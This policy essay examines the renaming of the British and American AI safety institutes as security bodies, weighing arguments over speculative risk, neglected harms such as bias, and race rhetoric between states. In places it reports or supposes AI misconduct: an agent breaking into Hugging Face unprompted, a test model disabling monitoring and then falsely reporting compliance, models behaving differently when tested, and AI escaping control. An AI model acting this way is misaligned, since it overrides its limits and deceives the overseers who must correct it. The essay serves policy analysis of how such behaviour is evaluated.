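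Kahn also points to San Francisco, which has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although big chains probably do find compliance easier. The comparison with AI is a little generous, because a kitchen inspection costs much less than a serious test for biological weapons. He notes that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than America's. This counters the claim that China is unregulated, but labelling content is a much lighter duty than waiting for a government to test a model.

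None of this is a strong argument against the two institutes. Sacks was attacking mandatory approval, which neither institute has ever had the power to require. A company can profit from a rule about a real danger, so its motives do not show whether the danger exists. Someone without a product to sell has to check, which is why the British government founded its institute. If Anthropic were exaggerating, competent government testers would be well placed to show it.

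### The charge of speculation

Sacks made the case against speculative harms in August 2025 (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025), writing that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He said those who feared a catastrophe had predicted that the leading model would rapidly improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths. Five American companies were competing at the frontier. He said models were also "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, and people had to prompt them heavily and check their work. Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, agreed that the latest models did not support the more extreme scenarios, whether destructive or utopian.

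Lutnick's instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" has a good principle behind it. A government laboratory has limited staff, and people can use a forecast that nobody can test to justify almost any restriction indefinitely. The instruction at least gives staff a way to decide what to leave out. Sacks was also careful, writing that the race was "highly dynamic", so his conclusion could change.

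He refuted only one forecast, though, and most of the institutes' work never relied on it. If five companies have equally good models, any of those models might help someone make a pathogen. Competition prevents one firm from getting far ahead of the others, but it doesn't make each firm's model follow instructions. The misuse risks weren't entirely speculative in 2025 either, given the UK institute's chemistry and biology results from the year before.

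Events in 2026 also moved the administration. Trump had revoked Biden's order on safety testing on the first day of his second term. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, officials became interested in testing again because of Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding ways to break into software that they considered it a national security risk. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120. A few months later, OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face without being told to. These events showed that two supposedly speculative dangers were real, though they did not confirm the prediction of a rapid take-off.

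Lutnick could reply that this is how his rule should work, with the government acting once someone has shown the danger. But a government needs trained testers before the dangerous model arrives, so it has to hire them while the danger is still only predicted.

Where the three charges succeed, they are reasons to keep an institute away from opinions, keep it voluntary and make it show its evidence. A minister could have done all of that without renaming the institute. The reason to change the name as well is political, and the people who stated it most clearly wanted to protect the institute's work.

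### The argument from survival

Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. An institute without legal powers depends on its government for money and on companies for access to models.
2. The new government distrusts the word "safety".
3. Most of the severe risks that the institute studies are also security risks, so its staff can describe them that way without lying.
4. A new name therefore costs little, and it may keep the staff, the access and the money.

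Advocates were giving this advice before Trump took office. *Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration* predicted that national security, closely followed by economic interests, would dominate any American AI regulation for the next four years, and recommended that safety projects change their strategy and framing to match.

*Making a conservative case for alignment* reports that its writers spent months meeting Republican policymakers, including senior congressional staff, and found them receptive to arguments about the risks of very advanced AI when approached "as authentically in-group". This is an account by advocates of their own meetings, with no comparison group, so it can't show how much the framing contributed. The writers raised lax security at the leading laboratories and Chinese theft of intellectual property, but they also explained how little anyone understands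 of what goes on inside a model, an ordinary safety argument that their listeners apparently took seriously.

The claim that the new American government distrusts the word "safety" is true of Vance and Lutnick, but it is easily stretched to their whole party. Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* disputes the belief, common among safety researchers after the 2024 election, that Republicans are simply "anti AI safety". The claim hardly applies in Britain, where Kyle's government had been running the institute under its old name since July 2024 and had shown little dislike of the name. A British version of the argument has to depend on the American administration's attitude, because most frontier companies are American and an institute that annoys the administration might lose access to them. Kyle never gave this as his reason for the renaming.

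Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that lobbies for AI policy in the public interest, responded to the American change in this spirit. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes its president, Brad Carson, who welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" as a sign of bipartisan support. He picked out the parts of Lutnick's list that a safety researcher would want to keep, such as model evaluation and the study of risks from domestic and foreign models. He also asked lawmakers to give the centre enough "resources and authority", which he thought were missing. ARI added that NIST's work on evaluating AI began in Trump's first term, which makes the centre partly Trump's own creation.

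Carson could not have known within days of the announcement whether the mission would continue, so his statement is not evidence that the work survived. It is better read as sensible lobbying to keep the mission going, by praising the administration for a commitment that Lutnick had made only in part.

### A whole strategy in security terms

The best source for the full argument, which Carson makes in only a few sentences, is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). It appeared a month after Vance's speech and was written by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They want governments to view AI "through a national security lens" and to treat it like nuclear, chemical and biological technology, as a source of national power that could also cause mass destruction.

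They name three threats to national security: rival states, terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control. They then propose three responses.

Deterrence is the most original part of the strategy. A state that races to build superintelligence endangers its rivals, because it could either lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. The rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Knowing this, each state has a reason to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

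Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. States would track advanced chips, companies would protect model weights from thieves and disloyal staff, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse. Competitiveness covers making chips domestically, using AI in the armed forces and writing laws for AI agents.

The paper's proposals are strong enough to cast doubt on the suspicion that "security" is just a polite word for deregulation. It recommends mandatory government tests of safeguards against weapons use, which neither institute could demand under its old name. It prefers legal liability to licensing, arguing that good practice changes too fast for most agencies to keep up. It also says that a hands-off approach, with no testing requirements for companies and no limits on who can buy their chips, is "neither a credible nor a coherent strategy" from a national security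 perspective.

The three writers also address the risk of extinction. They expect that a project that handed all AI research to AI systems and ran at full speed would probably lose control of them. As an example of an acceptable risk, they cite the physicist Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million on the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that states in a race would accept a risk above ten per cent.

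They set out to describe AI as a security problem, and their passages on misuse discuss terrorists, identity checks and attempts to get around safeguards. But when they explain how to prevent a loss of control, which involves no enemy, they use the older vocabulary of safety. They write about accidents, citing the gas leak at Bhopal and the meltdown at Chernobyl, and about protections like double-walled chemical tanks and the control rods that keep a reactor stable. They also refer to "modern safety engineering."

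### Two tests in three vocabularies

Suppose an institute runs two tests on the same model. In the first, testers give laboratory planning tasks to people with no training in biology. Half can use the model and half can use only a search engine, and the testers compare how close each group gets to a workable plan for making a pathogen. In the second, testers ask the model to speed up a piece of software but leave its monitoring on, which slows the software down. They check whether the model switches the monitoring off anyway and reports that it followed the instructions.

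| Vocabulary | The pathogen test | The disobedience test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Could people die because the model gives this help, and do its safeguards prevent it? | Does the model do what its makers intend when it could get away with something else? |
| Security | Could a hostile group use the model to get a weapon that it could not make alone? | Did an enemy plant this behaviour, or is the model itself the enemy? |
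| Standards | Do two laboratories get the same result, and is it below an agreed limit? | In what share of runs does the model follow the instruction? |

The pathogen test barely changes from row to row. The staff recruit the same people, set the same tasks, collect the same data and, if the result is worrying, give the same advice to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Only the report's introduction differs. Hendrycks and colleagues propose much the same test under the heading of malicious use. The security version leaves out the well-meaning scientist who follows the model's advice and makes something dangerous by mistake, but most people who worry about AI and biology worry about terrorists.

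The disobedience test is harder to translate into security terms. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) on the day of Kyle's announcement. The paper explains that people speak of safety when a thing might be faulty in itself, as in aviation or engineering, and of security when they fear an attack. The model that switched off the monitoring is faulty, but no attack took place. The Center warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus".

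A security officer could try to fill in the missing attacker by suggesting that a foreign power planted the behaviour. Lutnick's task list, which MeriTalk reprinted, limits the search for covert behaviour to adversaries' systems. That task would plainly cover a Chinese model that switched off the monitoring, but if an American model did the same thing for the same reason, the staff would have to justify the test under some other heading.

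Treating the model as the attacker, like a disloyal employee, works better. Hendrycks and colleagues do this when they list AI systems beside states and terrorists as threats. It leads to useful precautions, such as giving the model fewer permissions and having someone else check its work. But it also suggests a hostile purpose, when the model may only have learned in training that faster software earns a better score. An employer can dismiss a disloyal employee and keep the rest of the staff, but a developer who finds this fault has to ask what in the training produced it, whether it will appear in other tasks, and whether the next model will have it too. The word "safety" would have prompted those questions, but nobody asks them if the report ends once someone has contained the threat.

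The standards version has a different weakness, which is that a percentage doesn't distinguish concealed failures from ordinary errors unless somebody has decided in advance to count concealment separately. Suppose that the model follows the instruction in 98 runs out of 100, a respectable figure for many products, but in the other two it does the wrong thing and then gives a false account of it. Those two failures are much worse than ordinary errors because the operator has no reason to look for them. A model that can tell when it is being tested may also follow the instruction in every test run and then misbehave in actual use.

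The third step of the argument from survival holds for misuse but only partly for loss of control. An official can still say that the name includes loss of control, as Kyle did in Munich when he spoke of losing control of advanced AI. But the staff then depend on that official's definition, and a successor may read the name more literally.

### What the argument still has to prove

The argument from survival depends on two claims, the first of which is that the work continued. Continued testing for risks from pathogens and cyberattacks is not enough to show this, since even the institutes' critics wanted it. The disobedience test is a better indicator, because the new terms describe that work least well and a cautious manager would find it easiest to drop. The evidence on whether staff kept doing it comes from publications, budgets and staffing, and is covered later.

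The second claim is that keeping the old name would have done more harm than changing it, through closed offices, lost money or companies that stopped cooperating. This is much harder to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the old name. Canada and Singapore kept "safety" in the names of their institutes, but neither had to answer to Lutnick. Much also depends on what the critics disliked. A new name would have satisfied Lutnick and Sacks with little harm to anyone if they minded only the word, but if they minded the work, they would have kept objecting to it under any name, and the institutes would have given up the word without gaining anything.

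## The case that the new names left out harms people already suffer

Researchers who study pathogens or models that don't follow instructions can try to describe their work in security terms, but those who study discrimination mostly can't. Suppose testers give a model a thousand pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and count how often it picks the one with a name more common among white people over the one with a name more common among black people. Under the British government's broad definition of safety in 2023, this is an ordinary test of whether a product hurts people. It involves no attacker, weapon or threat to the state, so a security institute has no obvious reason to run it.

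Critics of the renamings argued that governments had narrowed public protection to the threats that states care about. No official body would then be responsible for discrimination, misinformation, effects on work and everyday failures. This argument resembles the older dispute over whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but a person can worry about extinction and also want someone to test the AI systems that screen job applications.

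### Two different British complaints

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which works to make data and AI serve society, made the complaint most directly. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes its associate director, Michael Birtwistle. He called national security an essential duty of government and fast action on criminal misuse "laudable", but objected that Kyle had cut bias from the UK institute's scope without making clear who would deal with the harms it had promised to study. He also wanted someone to examine AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

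Birtwistle pointed out that the International AI Safety Report, which Kyle cited on loss of control, treats bias, discrimination and privacy violations as well-established harms. Kyle used the report to support studying loss of control, the less certain danger, while dropping work on harms that were already happening.

His other evidence helps his case less. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Birtwistle cites scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warns that inaction could turn the public against AI. He was probably thinking of Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare claimants, and of the Dutch tax authority, which falsely accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. Both did terrible damage, but neither involved a frontier model. Robodebt relied on arithmetic,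 averaging people's annual income. An institute that tests the newest language models would have missed both scandals under either the old name or the new one.

Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, told the newspaper that the change was a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He feared that if the government stopped asking what data companies train their models on, the largest internet platforms would decide for themselves. The worry is reasonable, but training data was not one of the institute's four original areas of evaluation.

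The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the social consequences of AI, made a complaint that resembles Birtwistle's but differs in substance. Its statement, by chief AI scientist Khlaaf (2025), does not mention bias or discrimination. She took the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for military use. She argued that adversaries can attack weaknesses in such models and may be able to extract sensitive training data. She feared that superficial testing would give these systems a "clean chit", or official all-clear, before they were ready.

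The institute does not declare systems safe, but a defence official can still cite its testing of a model. Khlaaf's demand for evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships" is harder to meet, because the institute needs the goodwill of companies like Anthropic, with which the government had just reached an agreement. But her complaint is about how well the institute will do security work, so ministers could fully address it without anyone testing how AI handles job applications.

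The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours faster adoption of AI, thought the institute had always been too narrow. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti accuses the government of "doubling down" on narrow risks. She wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using the technology. Birtwistle wanted nearly the opposite from the institute, but he and Bhatti agreed that it was concentrating on a small set of dangers.

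### Carvão's argument about priorities

Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive at the Harvard Kennedy School, wrote *From Safety to Secure Innovation* the day after Lutnick's announcement. He at first rather liked the American change because he found its emphasis on standards reassuring. He explained that security covers the technical and operational side of AI, whereas safety can extend to the "sociotechnical" side, meaning what happens when a system interacts with real people and institutions. He considered the sociotechnical side plainly "out of fashion" in the administration, and ended by doubting that security would be enough.

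A month later he was more critical. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) describe the renaming as a move away from reducing long-term risk and keeping companies accountable, and toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness. They concede that a focus on security is easier to document and measure, but call it "potentially narrow".

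Part of the critics' evidence is that OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to reimagine the institute as a "single, efficient 'front door'" to the federal government. The tasks Lutnick listed in June resemble that request, but they are weak evidence of OpenAI's influence because Biden had already given the institute much the same role.

They also analysed 10,068 public comments on the administration's AI Action Plan. Close to 94% of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while a minority of Big Tech submissions, 41%, supported "accelerationism", their term for putting speed first. The commenters were self-selected and were responding to the plan, not to the institute's new name. The figures show that organised groups wanted more than innovation, but not what Lutnick's centre would stop doing.

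### The instructions to American research partners

More direct evidence came from a new cooperative agreement that NIST sent to outside researchers three months before the renaming. The recipients were members of a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations that NIST had set up to help the American institute develop ways of measuring AI. Wired reported on the agreement in March 2025, and EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’* reprints the story.

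According to Wired, the new text removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of members. NIST asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The text also dropped work on authenticating content, tracing its origin and labelling synthetic material, all of which help people recognise fakes.

NIST does not seem to have published that agreement, but other evidence supports the story. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, reported in April that the directive against ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. In the consortium's 2023 founding notice, NIST asked for expertise in AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, AI fairness and socio-technical methods. Its current call for new members, last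 updated in October 2026, omits all five but keeps explainability, workforce skills and economic analysis.

One of the reported deletions may not have lasted. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), which summarizes the formal notice that reopened the consortium in May 2026, lists "Authenticating Digital Content" among the focus areas.

| Change that Wired reported in March 2025 | Position in 2026 |
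|---|---|
| Safety, responsibility and fairness deleted from the list of skills | Still missing |
| Work on authenticating content deleted | Authentication is a focus area, according to PolicyRisk |
| "Ideological bias" added as a priority | Not in the public call for members |
| Testing tools to expand America's "global AI position" added | NIST says the consortium will promote American AI |

The phrase "ideological bias" gave bias a different meaning. In July 2025 Trump barred federal agencies from buying chatbots that display partisan bias. His order defined such bias in terms of diversity programmes, critical race theory and "transgenderism", according to WBHM's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*. Kyle had argued that scientists should not decide what counts as bias, and with this order Trump decided it for them. A model that marks down black applicants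 would fail a fairness test, but it might pass a test for ideological bias, depending on how the tester wrote it.

The partners who spoke to Wired reacted differently to the new agreement. One, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal, predicted that AI would become "unfair, discriminatory, unsafe, and deployed irresponsibly", and criticised colleagues who had befriended Republicans to stay involved in decisions. Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit research group Eleuther, was less surprised and thought rewriting the plan was "necessary to continue to exist". This is the argument from survival again, but here the partners had to give up fairness as a stated aim to survive and could not simply rename it.

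Wired could not tell whether the new wording would change much of the research, and it is still difficult to tell. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST has not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, though NIST did publish an account of the first plenary meeting. In July 2026 NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* said activities should "resume in earnest" in August, so the new instructions may have applied to very little work for more than a year.

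Outsiders may now learn even less, because the amended agreement limits members' public statements about the consortium to one approved paragraph, which refers to "innovative and secure" AI. Members can reshare NIST's own announcements but must send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. A member who repeated what Biderman told Wired would now risk a dispute with NIST.

### What the institutes had done about social harms

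The renamings could have removed protection, as the critics say, only if the institutes had been providing some. In its founding paper the UK government gave examples of chatbots that encouraged harmful actions, promoted radical views or offered biased advice, and warned that realistic false content could reduce trust in information. The institute did some work on these problems. In early 2024 it published a case study on whether language models give different career advice to people from different backgrounds, and later that year it opened a grants programme on protecting society from harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. But its main results of May 2024 did not cover bias, and neither did the joint test with the Americans that November.

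The American institute did more work on fakes than on discrimination. In November 2024 NIST published guidance on synthetic content, including watermarks and records of a file's origin. NIST's substantial report on bias in AI came out in 2022, before the institute existed. So when the two governments changed the names, they gave up a commitment on discrimination that the institutes had barely begun to fulfil, but neither closed a large testing programme.

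Since the renaming, the UK institute has published more on social harm than Birtwistle's statement suggested it would. In a study that *Science* published in December 2025, its staff and university colleagues had 19 language models argue about politics with almost 77,000 people in Britain. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This is research on misinformation, although the announcement of the new name did not describe such work that way.

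The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the same month, covers emotional reliance. About a third of the people in its British survey had used AI for emotional support or companionship in the previous year, and about one in 25 did so every day. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute released RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. It covers text and speech in five languages and appears under the heading "Human Influence".

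Research on loneliness is harder to justify as security work than research on persuasion, which a hostile government could use. Kyle's institute therefore went on studying at least one harm that involves no enemy and no obvious state interest, which counts against the broadest version of the argument that its work narrowed. The narrower criticism about bias has held up better. Since February 2025 the institute does not seem to have published any comparable work on discrimination, a subject that ministers found politically awkward, although unequal treatment by a model is no harder to measure than emotional reliance.

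The American record is more limited. When NIST relaunched the consortium in 2026, it announced six task groups, including one called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL). This group will work with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence. The work might help other people too, but giving an analyst a misleading summary is a very different harm from denying a job applicant an interview. Another group will develop tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI more generally, so NIST has not entirely abandoned the wider subject.

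### Whether someone else covers these harms

Kyle replied to the critics that his department dealt with bias "in other places". Regulators deal with it too, and their powers don't depend on the institute's name. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can act against an employer who discriminates, whether a manager or a computer chose the candidates. The Information Commissioner's Office oversees how organisations use personal data, including in automated decisions.

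A small institute also has to choose which risks to work on, and if it can hire one more scientist, there is a good case for hiring a chemist. University researchers can test a public model for bias with a few hundred pounds and a list of names, but they can't lawfully obtain the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model would help someone build a chemical weapon. In scandals like Robodebt, claimants needed lawyers and auditors inside the welfare system more than they needed evaluators of frontier models.

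The reply is weaker where the fault lies in the model itself. An employer may buy a screening tool from a small firm that built it on a frontier model. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection, the employer sees only a score, and the firm may not know how its supplier trained the model. A regulator can investigate employers one by one, but the institute, which often sees models before release, could find the fault before hundreds of firms build on it. University researchers usually can't test the model until it is public, when much of the harm may already have begun.

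Kyle's alternatives were also modest. The Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition that opened in 2023, offered up to £400,000 for a handful of projects, while the Taskforce that became the institute began with £100 million. Both programmes he named were in his department, which the prime minister later broke up. Some of the harms on Birtwistle's list are also not offences. An employer who replaces staff with software has usually broken no law, so a regulator has nothing to enforce, but somebody still has to measure the effect. The government did set up a unit on AI and the future of work, separate from the institute, in January 2026.

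The reply hardly holds in the United States, and Lutnick didn't offer it. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a rule or tool puts one group at a disadvantage without anyone intending it. Biased models usually discriminate in this way. Three months later the White House was also planning to remove references to diversity and misinformation from the federal guidelines on AI, WBHM reported. Job applicants can still sue an employer under civil rights law, but they would have to discover the pattern of discrimination themselves.

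## The case that national-interest language feeds rivalry between states

Some critics fear that if ministers describe AI as a contest for national advantage, rival governments will believe them and respond by building faster and testing less. Lutnick's statement, which refers to "adversary AI systems" and to American dominance of standards, gives more grounds for this concern than anything Kyle wrote.

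### Securitisation

The theory behind this worry comes from *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, which treats security as something people do with words. An official makes a "securitising move" by declaring that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable and asking to break the usual rules to deal with it. The move becomes securitisation only if the relevant audience accepts it. For example, a finance minister who says that the currency is weak is practising ordinary politics. She securitises the currency if she says that the country will collapse by Friday unless she can freeze bank accounts without a vote, and parliament lets her.

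Buzan and his colleagues generally preferred to keep problems in ordinary politics, where people can argue about a policy's drawbacks without seeming disloyal. The four main elements of their framework fit the two renamings unevenly.

| Element | Kyle, February 2025 | Lutnick, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares the threat | The technology secretary, at a security conference | The commerce secretary, in a press statement |
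| What needs protection | The British public, from weapons, crime and loss of control | American security and technological leadership |
| Who has to accept it | Unclear: perhaps Parliament, the public and AI companies | Unclear: perhaps Congress and AI companies |
| Exceptional measures | None | None |

Neither minister asked for exceptional powers, and it is ordinary for a government to set up a team on AI and crime. Lutnick complained that his predecessors had used national security as a pretext for control, and critics of securitisation make a similar complaint about governments in general. The intended audience is also unclear, since neither minister needed a vote to change an institute's name.

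The theory fits the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China much better. Biden imposed broad controls in October 2022, a year before either institute existed. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Lutnick's department tightened them on 16 November 2026 to cover overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump went further that Friday and said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. These are unusual limits on trade. Officials defend the chip controls by citing the rivalry with China, and the institutes' names played no visible part in any of the limits.

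AI remained part of security politics after governments dropped the language of existential risk. Warning that AI could kill everyone is also a securitising move, with humanity as the thing to protect. Buzan and his colleagues observed that appeals on behalf of a nation last, while those on behalf of all humankind rarely do, partly because rivalry with another group strengthens people's attachment to their own. If they were right, a government that speaks of protecting the nation instead of humanity will win support at home more easily, but by drawing on the rivalry that critics fear.

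### Talk of a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that both a real race and the story of one could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. The story alone can have these effects because governments act on what they think their rivals are doing. A related problem is the security dilemma, in which each side arms itself for protection, the other side takes this as a threat, and both end up less safe. An older Hoover Institution text warned that mistrust and misperception were already worsening this dilemma between the United States and China.

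Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* argues against the story that the United States and China are racing towards an AI lead so large that the winner will dominate the loser. He and several co-authors then traced how American companies had used the idea of a race with China in their lobbying, and one of them described the findings in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer. In 2017, for example, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence, and that his company needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety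 tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

Transformer also gives reasons to doubt that China is racing to build AGI. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state programme to build AGI would need to do. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

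This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but weaker evidence against a race of any kind. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and a government can change its plans or keep some secret. Two countries can also compete hard without agreeing on what winning means. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* objects more modestly that Washington treats AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor" when neither country can achieve real dominance.

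The best evidence that national-interest language itself does harm is an anecdote. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan's language made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a plausible account of how one government's rhetoric weakens advocates of caution in another country, but it is a single remark. The other evidence comes mostly from documents and interviews, which can show that companies and officials used race language but not what governments would have done without it. Measuring the language's effect would require comparing similar policy decisions made with and without it, and there are few such decisions.

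Using the word "safety" does not prevent people from encouraging rivalry between states. Before the talks with China began, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard. People known for their concern about safety have also promoted the idea of an AI race. Dario Amodei warned that China might overtake America economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first, and he argued for tighter chip controls. Much of this happened while the American institute still had "Safety" in its name.

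### A game between two states

An example from game theory shows how talk could matter. Each of two states chooses either to restrain itself, by testing every model fully before release, or to race, by skipping most of the tests. The scores are invented and measure how much each state likes the result. The example leaves out accidents at first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 12 |
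| **A races** | A 12, B 4 | A 8, B 8 |

A does better by racing whether B restrains itself (12 against 10) or races (8 against 4). The same is true for B, so both race and get 8, although both would have preferred the 10 from mutual restraint. In this prisoner's dilemma, race rhetoric does no extra harm, because each state would race whatever it believed about the other.

Now suppose that each state that races has a one in ten chance of causing an accident in which both states lose 30 points. For example, an AI agent might escape human control and shut down hospitals in both countries. Each state that races therefore lowers both states' scores by an average of 3 points.

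| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A 10, B 10 | A 1, B 9 |
| **A races** | A 9, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

A should hold back if it expects B to hold back (10 against 9) and race if it expects B to race (2 against 1). It is now stable for both states to hold back or for both to race, since neither gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

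A's best choice now depends on *q*, the probability it assigns to B racing. A can expect 10 − 9*q* points from restraint and 9 − 7*q* from racing, so restraint is better when *q* is below one half. At 40%, restraint brings 6.4 points and racing 6.2. If a run of alarming speeches raises A's estimate to 60%, restraint brings 4.6 and racing 4.8, so A races even though B has done nothing. B then sees A racing and races too, and each gets 2 points instead of 10.

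A's choice depends as much on the losses it fears from accidents as on its belief about B. If *L* is the average loss from each racing state (3 in the example above), restraint is better for A when *q*, the probability it assigns to B racing, is below (*L* − 2)/2. At an *L* of 3.5, A should hold back even if it is 70% sure that B is racing. Whatever B does, A should hold back if *L* is above 4 and race if *L* is below 2.

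Restraint holds only if both states share the fear. If B puts *L* at only 1, B will race whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will race too unless its own *L* is above 4. Officials can also end restraint by exaggerating the prize. They might convince A that a lone winner would gain lasting dominance, worth 14 points instead of 12. With *L* at 3, racing against a restrained rival would then bring A 11 points, more than the 10 from mutual restraint, which restores the prisoner's dilemma.

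Unlike the two governments in this example, real governments deal with each other repeatedly and often cannot see whether a rival has skipped its tests, and in America private companies make most of the decisions. The example shows how words could start a race, but not how often this happens.

### Weaker limits on risk

In the game, a state that races skips its tests. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes a less obvious way to cut corners, in which officials keep testing but never agree on what counts as passing. Heidy Khlaaf, who had already criticised the UK institute's defence partnership, wrote the paper with Sarah Myers West, a colleague at the AI Now Institute. They compare AI testing with the methods that nuclear engineers developed during the Cold War.

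They follow Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found modern risk analysis. In Starr's approach, experts estimate how likely and how severe a harm would be, and a democratic society decides how much of that risk to accept. The result is a risk threshold, above which somebody has to act. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Engineers now use similar limits for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. The strictest class allows at most one failure in every 10,000 times the equipment is needed, and the loosest allows up to one in ten.

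The model in the earlier example, which followed an instruction in 98 runs out of 100, would fall in the loosest class. The comparison is rough, because those classes apply to a particular safety function in a particular plant, and nobody has said what the model is supposed to protect. Khlaaf and Myers West make largely the same point. A general test of what a model can do has no defined use, no list of hazards and no agreed limit, so an army cannot use it to judge whether the model is reliable enough to help choose targets.

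Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have given old engineering terms new meanings, a practice they call "safety revisionism". Their main example is the safety case, which to an engineer is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific job in a specific setting. AI companies have used the term for much broader claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying how likely a catastrophe would have to be before the claim failed. A defence buyer who sees the term may assume that the claim has met the engineering standard. The supposed race with China also gives buyers a reason to accept a faulty system, since falling behind looks worse. Khlaaf and Myers West think this would weaken American security, the goal it is meant to serve, because commercial models give an enemy new ways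 to attack military systems.

They name the UK institute among the government bodies that take this approach. Restoring its old name would not answer their criticism, because they think "safety" had lost its engineering meaning while the institutes still used the word. They blame AI safety advocates as well as industry for this.

Khlaaf and Myers West are too sweeping about those advocates. Hendrycks and his co-authors cited Compton's limit for the first atomic bomb, which is the kind of number that Khlaaf and Myers West say is missing. A failure rate also makes less sense for misuse, because a terrorist will keep trying until something works. Their argument is much stronger for military purchases. An evaluator can report what a model does in a test, but a commander also needs to know how often it will fail at the actual task and who decided that this failure rate was acceptable.

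### Hotlines between enemies

Security language has also helped rivals to cooperate. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals. In 1972 they signed their first treaties limiting missiles, along with an agreement to stop their ships and aircraft from harassing one another at sea. The two governments still treated each other as enemies, but each feared a war that nobody had chosen, and officials responsible for security had the authority to make the agreements.

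These cases suggest that the effect of calling AI a matter of national security depends on which danger the official describes. In the game, warning that the rival is about to win raises *q* or the value of the prize, which makes a race more likely. Warning that an accident could hurt both countries raises *L*, which makes a race less likely.

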